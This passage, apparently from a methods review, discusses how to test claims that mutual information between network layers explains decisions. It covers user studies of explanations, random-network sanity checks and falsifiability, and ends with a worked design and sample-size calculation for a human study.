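No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, not even the linear model's own weights, which describe that model completely. The figures cover all 30 reviews, including the first few, so they may understate what people had learned by the end. The result is still discouraging for mutual information between layers, which describes a network far less completely than the weights describe the linear model.

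Editing was a more sensitive test. Arora and colleagues say that seeing the linear model's weights significantly improved people's edits on the test reviews, but their table gives only weak evidence for this, an improvement of 2.9 points with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0. The evidence for the cue words is much stronger. Arora and colleagues found these words by training a linear model to imitate BERT's answers and listing the 20 words it most strongly associated with each class. People who saw the lists reduced BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the control group, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9.

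Like layer information, the cue words are a global explanation, because they describe BERT's behaviour over many reviews. Global explanations can therefore help people, at least when they suggest something to do. A participant who knows that a word makes BERT more likely to answer "fake" can delete it, but knowing that BERT's sixth layer has 0.8 bits of information about the label doesn't suggest any edit.

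### What people already know

Chen and colleagues tested how people's existing beliefs affect their use of explanations. The 242 participants used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw a prediction, supposedly from a model, and an explanation of which of the two features had mattered more. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves to control how well these matched common beliefs.

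The researchers replaced the names "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B" for 106 of the participants. These participants agreed with the predictions 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real names. Half of the predictions contradicted common beliefs about income, so people who recognised the features had a reason to disagree.

Of the 136 people who saw the real names, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When a prediction matched these beliefs, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% if it highlighted age (p = 0.017). The predictions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the explanations.

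Most people probably have as little intuition about bits in a layer as about "feature A", so showing them layer information might make them more willing to follow a network without helping them understand it. This is only a guess, because the experiment used features that had lost their meaning, and nobody has tried the same with an unfamiliar measure.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They imagine an alien who understands no human language and sees a model highlight "basketball" when it assigns a text to the sports category. The alien can learn that the model associates this string with this category, and so get better at predicting the model's output. But it can't judge whether the association is sensible, so it gets no better at noticing the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of both points for explanations that depend only on the model.

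The proof that explanations can help people predict a model assumes that people process all available information rationally. Chen and colleagues say this assumption gives an upper limit on understanding and ignores psychological effects such as difficulty with numbers. Arora's participants fell well short of that limit with the linear model.

### Mutual information in place of participants

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, measured how much information explanations provide, but did so without human participants. They tested methods that highlight words to show where a language model got its answer. For example, they gave a model a passage that falsely places the headquarters of the football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model answers Ankara, it used the passage, and if it answers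 Newport, it used what it had learned in training.

A highlighting method gives every word in the passage a score. Sun and colleagues take the five highest scores, S, and calculate

I(S;Y) / H(Y)

where Y is the source that the model used. A value of 0.2 means that the scores remove 20% of the uncertainty about the source. They treat this as a measure of simulatability.

To estimate the remaining uncertainty for each case, the researchers find the five other cases with the most similar scores and count how often the model used the passage in them. If it did in four, they put the probability that the model used the passage at 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. They average this uncertainty over all cases and compare it with H(Y). With one conflicting passage, a method that removes each word in turn scored about 19.8%, and their own method, MechLight, scored about 16.5%. With two passages,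 the removal method scored 17.9% and MechLight scored 24.9%.

Five neighbours are too few for these percentages to mean much. Suppose the two sources are equally common and the scores are unrelated to which one the model used. The neighbours will then split 5–0 in 1/16 of cases, 4–1 in 5/16 and 3–2 in 10/16. The average uncertainty is 0.83 bits instead of 1, so the formula gives about 17% when the true value is zero. Several published values are close to that. For two weaker methods, Sun and colleagues report that about 91% of the uncertainty remained, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation as they describe it.

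They acknowledge that the measure is prone to overfitting, and they add another in which a small network predicts the source for each case before it learns the answer. This avoids the bias from counting neighbours. The new measure showed similar trends, so the ranking of the methods may be right even if the percentages are not.

Even a perfect estimate would describe an ideal reader who can use any pattern in the scores, however subtle. Suppose the highest score is 0.31 whenever the model uses the passage and 0.30 whenever it doesn't. The ideal reader could then identify the source with certainty from the scores, but the two highlights would look identical on a screen. The ideal reader also has far more experience than a person. Sun and colleagues used up to 1,000 or 2,000 cases for each dataset and type of passage, while Hase and Bansal's participants studied 16 examples.

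The ideal reader may also succeed even if the scores explain nothing. MechLight takes its scores from a single attention head, a part of the model that draws on some words more than others. It picks one head if the model used the passage and may pick a different one if the model used its memory. The scores could reveal which one the model used merely because different heads produce different scores. Arora and colleagues had a similar worry, that an explanation can give away the answer, so they withheld explanations during testing.

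The true mutual information could be lower or higher than the information that people get, because people also read the passage and see which words are highlighted, and S includes neither. If people saw only the five scores, the true mutual information would be an upper limit, since by the data processing inequality their guesses could not contain more information about the source than the scores do. In that case, a value of zero would rule out the scores as a useful explanation.

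A measure of usable information could replace the ideal reader with one that has human limits, but choosing a suitable family of readers would first require testing people. Language models could also substitute for people, but Poché and colleagues found that these models can do well at simulation without any explanations. Sun and colleagues say that human studies remain valuable for assessing how useful people think explanations are. Such studies are at least as necessary for finding out what people understand.

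The calculation is still useful for comparing highlighting methods, because the researchers know which source the model used. If a method's scores look the same regardless of the source used, the method probably isn't worth testing with people.

### Satisfaction, trust and speed

Much of what researchers ask participants has little to do with understanding. People's ratings were a poor guide in Hase and Bansal's tests, and low effort can also be misleading. In the experiment with reward maps, a designer who only wanted to reduce workload would choose the simplest map, which had a single region and so doesn't show where the rewards are.

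People can also pay attention to an explanation without learning from it. In the hotel review study, people shown LIME explanations made 67.2% of their first substitutions on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% expected from random editing. Yet they did no better than the group without explanations.

Trust is desirable only when the model deserves it. In the income experiment, people agreed with the predictions most when they didn't know what the features were, so their agreement can't be a sign that they understood the model. Arora and colleagues mention another study, of a model that predicted people's ages, in which none of the explanations affected how much participants trusted the model. That result doesn't show whether participants understood the model, either.

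Speed can mean how fast a computer produces an explanation or how fast a person answers. *Learning to Explain* presents L2X as the first method to explain a black-box model in real time, which is a claim about computing time. People may answer quickly because an explanation is clear or because they ignored it. Arora and colleagues excluded recruits who guessed within five seconds, since they could hardly have read the review.

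In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility from whether it helps users achieve a goal. The thesis includes a 2026 study, with Warren and others, of how evidence and written explanations help people check a model's verdicts on factual claims. People can achieve this goal without understanding the model, for example by reading the evidence and deciding whether the claim is true.

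## What evidence an interpretability claim would need

Faithfulness and usefulness to people are separate standards, so showing that mutual information between layers explains a network's decisions requires more than one kind of evidence. Researchers have proposed standards of evidence for explanations since at least 2017, mostly for other methods such as heat maps, but these standards also apply to mutual information.

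### Tests with people and without them

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. By this definition, whether a number of bits is interpretable depends on the person it is presented to. The paper also describes three ways to evaluate an explanation.

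In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task or part of it. For example, doctors use the explanation while diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim think an important baseline is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do, such as predicting a model's output.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers score explanations on a formal stand-in for quality, such as the size of a decision tree, instead of testing them on people. This costs little, but it works best once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one. Nobody seems to have shown this for bits per layer, so a chart with fewer bits or smoother curves isn't necessarily easier to understand.

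Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule is that the evaluation should match the claim, but researchers rarely test claims about people with human studies. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) included a human study. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the search would miss studies that used other terms, and some of the 18,254 papers may not have claimed to help people.

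### Comparisons with random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the new maps with the originals. In another, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

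Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Randomizing the weights hardly changed the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which resembled the output of an edge detector that uses no network. Yet Guided Grad-CAM nearly matched information bottleneck attribution in the degradation tests described earlier, so a method can do well on a test of faithfulness even if its maps barely depend on the weights.

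Judging by eye was unreliable too. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals.

Exact mutual information would fail both tests in most deterministic networks because its value is nearly always the same for random and trained networks. Usable information can pass them because a limited reader may extract more from trained layers than from random ones.

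Failing such a test isn't always decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images. Its experiments used images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the object that determined the label and passed. If an image contains only one object, most maps will probably highlight it whatever the network's weights are.

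*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

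For a network, the researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions, the trained network has to beat all of them to reach p = 1/21, or 0.048.

In one experiment, linear probes predicted from BERT's layers whether a film review was positive. They did far better than guessing in every layer, but they weren't significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. The random layers probably preserve enough information about a review's words for a probe to learn which words are positive. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers.

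A comparison with a random network measures different things depending on which parts are randomised. To study a language model's knowledge of geography, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the starting word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45 from the starting vectors and about 0.38 after the random layers. It did slightly better after the trained layers than after the random ones. This comparison measures what the trained layers add to the word vectors, whereas randomising everything would measure what training adds to the whole network.

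### Claims that could turn out to be false

Passing a comparison with random networks is of little use if the claim itself is vague. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and appealing pictures. They show how to improve a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. The right-hand column below adapts their example to layers:

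| Hypothesis | About selective neurons | About layer information |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | They are the foundation of how a network works. | Information is the basis of the network's decisions. |
| Weak | If they matter, we should find some. | If colour matters, some layer should have information about it. |
| Average | If the network needs them, removing them should lower accuracy. | If the network needs a layer's information about colour, removing it should lower accuracy. |
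| Strong | Accuracy should fall in proportion to their selectivity, on images with that feature. If the network relies on patterns across neurons instead, removing those should do more damage. | Accuracy should fall in proportion to the bits removed, on inputs where colour matters. Removing random directions should do less damage. |

No result could contradict the very weak version. The weak version is testable but too easy to confirm, since probes find properties such as tense even in networks whose training didn't require them. The strong version includes a prediction about size and a description of what would happen if a rival explanation were true.

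*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims should be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. It imagines a translation model whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One of the model's neurons makes the Spanish translation masculine. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. The training data can't distinguish these explanations, so the researcher needs new examples, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

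A layer's mutual information with a feature doesn't show whether the layer encodes that feature or another one correlated with it. If every circle in a dataset is red and every square is blue, a layer has as much information about colour as about shape. To separate the two, an analyst has to measure the layer's information about each on data where colour and shape vary independently.

### Do tools for experts need a test with lay users?

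Many researchers who publish layer charts intend them for other experts, not the public. A voltmeter is useful to electricians even though most householders can't interpret its readings, so it would be odd to reject a layer chart because people recruited online can't read it.

This objection seems right, but it only changes who should take part in the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim list expertise as one factor that may affect which explanation a user needs. Experts also want different things. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors and judges mainly want to reach the correct answer themselves, while developers look for the model's errors and auditors check whether it complies with the law.

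"This chart helps experts understand the network" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that when engineers choose a layer to remove, the network loses less accuracy if they have seen the chart than if they have seen only validation results.

There are two exceptions. First, if a program uses the values to choose layers, as in the work on draft models, nobody has to understand them, and the program's performance is the right test. "Useful" would then be a more accurate word than "interpretable". Second, an expert may use a chart just to get ideas, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its standards. The ideas still need testing before anyone presents them as findings.

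### A test for each claim

Each of the four claims about layer information needs a different test:

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The number measures information. | Estimate it on synthetic data with a known true value. | The errors are as large as the differences between layers in the chart. |
| It describes a stable property of the layer. | Repeat the measurement with other estimators, random starts and samples, and compare it with random networks. | The order of the layers keeps changing, or random networks have similar values. |
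| The network uses the information. | Predict the effects of interventions, then carry them out on unseen cases. | The predictions are no better than those from a simple rule, such as one based on depth. |
| People understand decisions better. | Compare people with and without the number on a stated task. | They do no better with it, or do equally well with another network's chart. |

The synthetic data should have as many dimensions as the real layers and no more samples than the real study, because estimators that work for five units can fail for a hundred. Researchers should also use the same settings for both. Spiridonov and colleagues compared their measure of recoverability with the information in simple cases where they could calculate it. The measure followed the information closely with the best possible decoder, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but less closely with restricted decoders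 like those they used on real networks.

When checking stability, researchers have to compare estimates of the same quantity, such as usable information for the same family of readers. They also have to correct for the number of layers they test. If they test 12 layers at the 5% level and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one false positive. Dividing 5% by 12 corrects for this, but getting a p-value below the resulting threshold of 0.0042 takes at least 239 random networks.

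To test whether the network uses the information, researchers could take 20 trained networks and, in ten of them, measure layer information and the damage caused by interventions. They would then fit a rule that predicts damage from information, and publish its predictions for the other ten networks before intervening on them.

The stronger claim that a network needed to learn a property requires an experiment that changes training. Leavitt and Morcos describe earlier work in which they penalised networks during training for having neurons that respond very differently to different classes. The networks learned largely without such neurons, and some performed better. Removing the neurons from a trained network could not have shown this, because that network had learned to work with them.

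A measure can fail as an estimate of information and still pass the other tests. For example, binned estimates track clustering. If that clustering predicted the effects of interventions, researchers could keep the measure but should stop calling it information.

### A worked study

The proposed study below would test whether a layer-information chart helps people understand a network's decisions. All its numbers are assumed.

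The researchers train a network to distinguish leaves from two species of oak that most people can't tell apart. They plant a shortcut in the training photographs by making the tip of the leaf point left in 95% of the photographs of one species and right in 95% of those of the other. To check that the network uses this shortcut, they mirror 1,000 new photographs, which reverses the direction of the tip without changing the species. They continue only if at least 90% of the network's answers change. They also train a second network of the same design on photographs where the shortcut is a light or dark background and the tips point in random directions.

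The chart shows how many bits of information each layer contains about each of five properties: tip direction, background, leaf size, sharpness and species. The measure should already have passed the synthetic-data and stability tests. The photographs used for measuring are separate from the training set. The five properties vary independently in these photographs, because otherwise information about the species would also count as information about the tip direction, as in the translation example.

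The researchers should compare the two networks' charts before recruiting anyone. Both networks may retain plenty of information about the tip, even though only one uses it. If the charts look the same, nobody could use them to find the shortcut, so the claim has already failed for this kind of chart.

Everyone in the study sees 20 photographs with the first network's answers, and a list of the five properties. The researchers assign people at random to four groups:

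- One group sees the predictions alone. Comparing it with the layer-information group tests whether the chart helps at all.
- One group sees the layer-information chart.
- One group sees the same kind of chart from the second network, but believes it describes the first. Comparing it with the layer-information group tests whether the chart's content matters or whether people just try harder when they have a chart. The researchers tell these people the truth afterwards.
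- One group sees how accurately a linear probe can detect the same five properties in each layer. Comparing it with the layer-information group tests whether bits add anything to a simpler measure.

Each person then sees 20 new photographs with the network's answers, and an edited version of each, and predicts the network's answer to the edited version. Every edit changes two of four properties: the tip, the background, the leaf's size and the sharpness. The researchers use the six possible pairs about equally often. Three pairs include the tip, so about half of the edits change the network's answer, and someone who always predicts "no change" scores about 50%.

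The chart can stay on the screen during testing, so people don't have to remember it. It is the same for every photograph, so it can't give away individual answers, unlike the explanations that Arora and colleagues withheld. At the end, each person chooses from the list the property they think the network mainly relies on.

### How many people it needs

Suppose people are right 60% of the time with the predictions alone and 70% with the chart. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level. If every answer were independent, the number of answers per group would be

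n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

But answers from the same person tend to be alike, so 20 answers from one person contain less evidence than one answer from each of 20 people. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.05, the required number increases by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

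Each group then needs 353 × 1.95 ≈ 688 answers. At 20 answers per person, this is about 35 people per group, or 140 in total. Other assumptions give very different numbers:

| Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|
| As above | 35 |
| Stricter significance level to allow for three comparisons | 46 |
| The chart raises accuracy only from 60% to 65% | 143 |
| People who find the shortcut answer everything correctly, and the rest guess | 93 |

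The last row may be the most realistic. If 40% of people find the shortcut with the chart and 20% find it without, the averages are still 70% and 60%, but each person's answers are much more alike, with correlations of about 0.29 with the chart and 0.17 without. The researchers should run a small pilot study to see which assumption is closer before settling on 35.

Each person answers the question about the shortcut only once, so it needs even more people. With five options, lucky guesses would raise the shares of correct answers to 52% and 36%, and detecting that difference would take about 147 people per group.

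Arora and colleagues divided participants into five cohorts with different test reviews, so that the result didn't depend on a few reviews, and accounted for differences between cohorts in their analysis. The researchers could do the same, and could also add an editing task in which people try to change the network's answer with a single edit.

### Reading the results

Four possible patterns show why the study needs all the groups. The figures are percentages of correct predictions:

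| Predictions alone | Layer information | Other network's chart | Probe accuracy | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 | The chart's content helps, and more than probe accuracy does. |
| 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 | The chart's content helps, but bits add nothing to probe accuracy. |
| 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | Any chart helps, perhaps because people look more carefully. |
| 60 | 60 | 45 | 60 | People believe the chart, but the correct one doesn't help them. |

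In the last pattern, the correct chart beats the other network's chart by 15 points because the other chart misleads people. Someone who thinks the network relies on the background would be right for only two of the six pairs of edits, which is worse than guessing. Without the group given only predictions, the 15-point difference could look like a success.

If the groups score about the same, the chart may still have a small effect. With 35 people per group and a correlation of 0.05, the 95% interval for a difference extends about 7 points either way. The researchers could rule out a large benefit but not one of 5 points.

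Even the best result would apply only to people like the participants and to networks with a single strong shortcut that appears on the chart. To show that the chart helps engineers find unknown faults, a study would have to recruit engineers and leave the planted property off the list.
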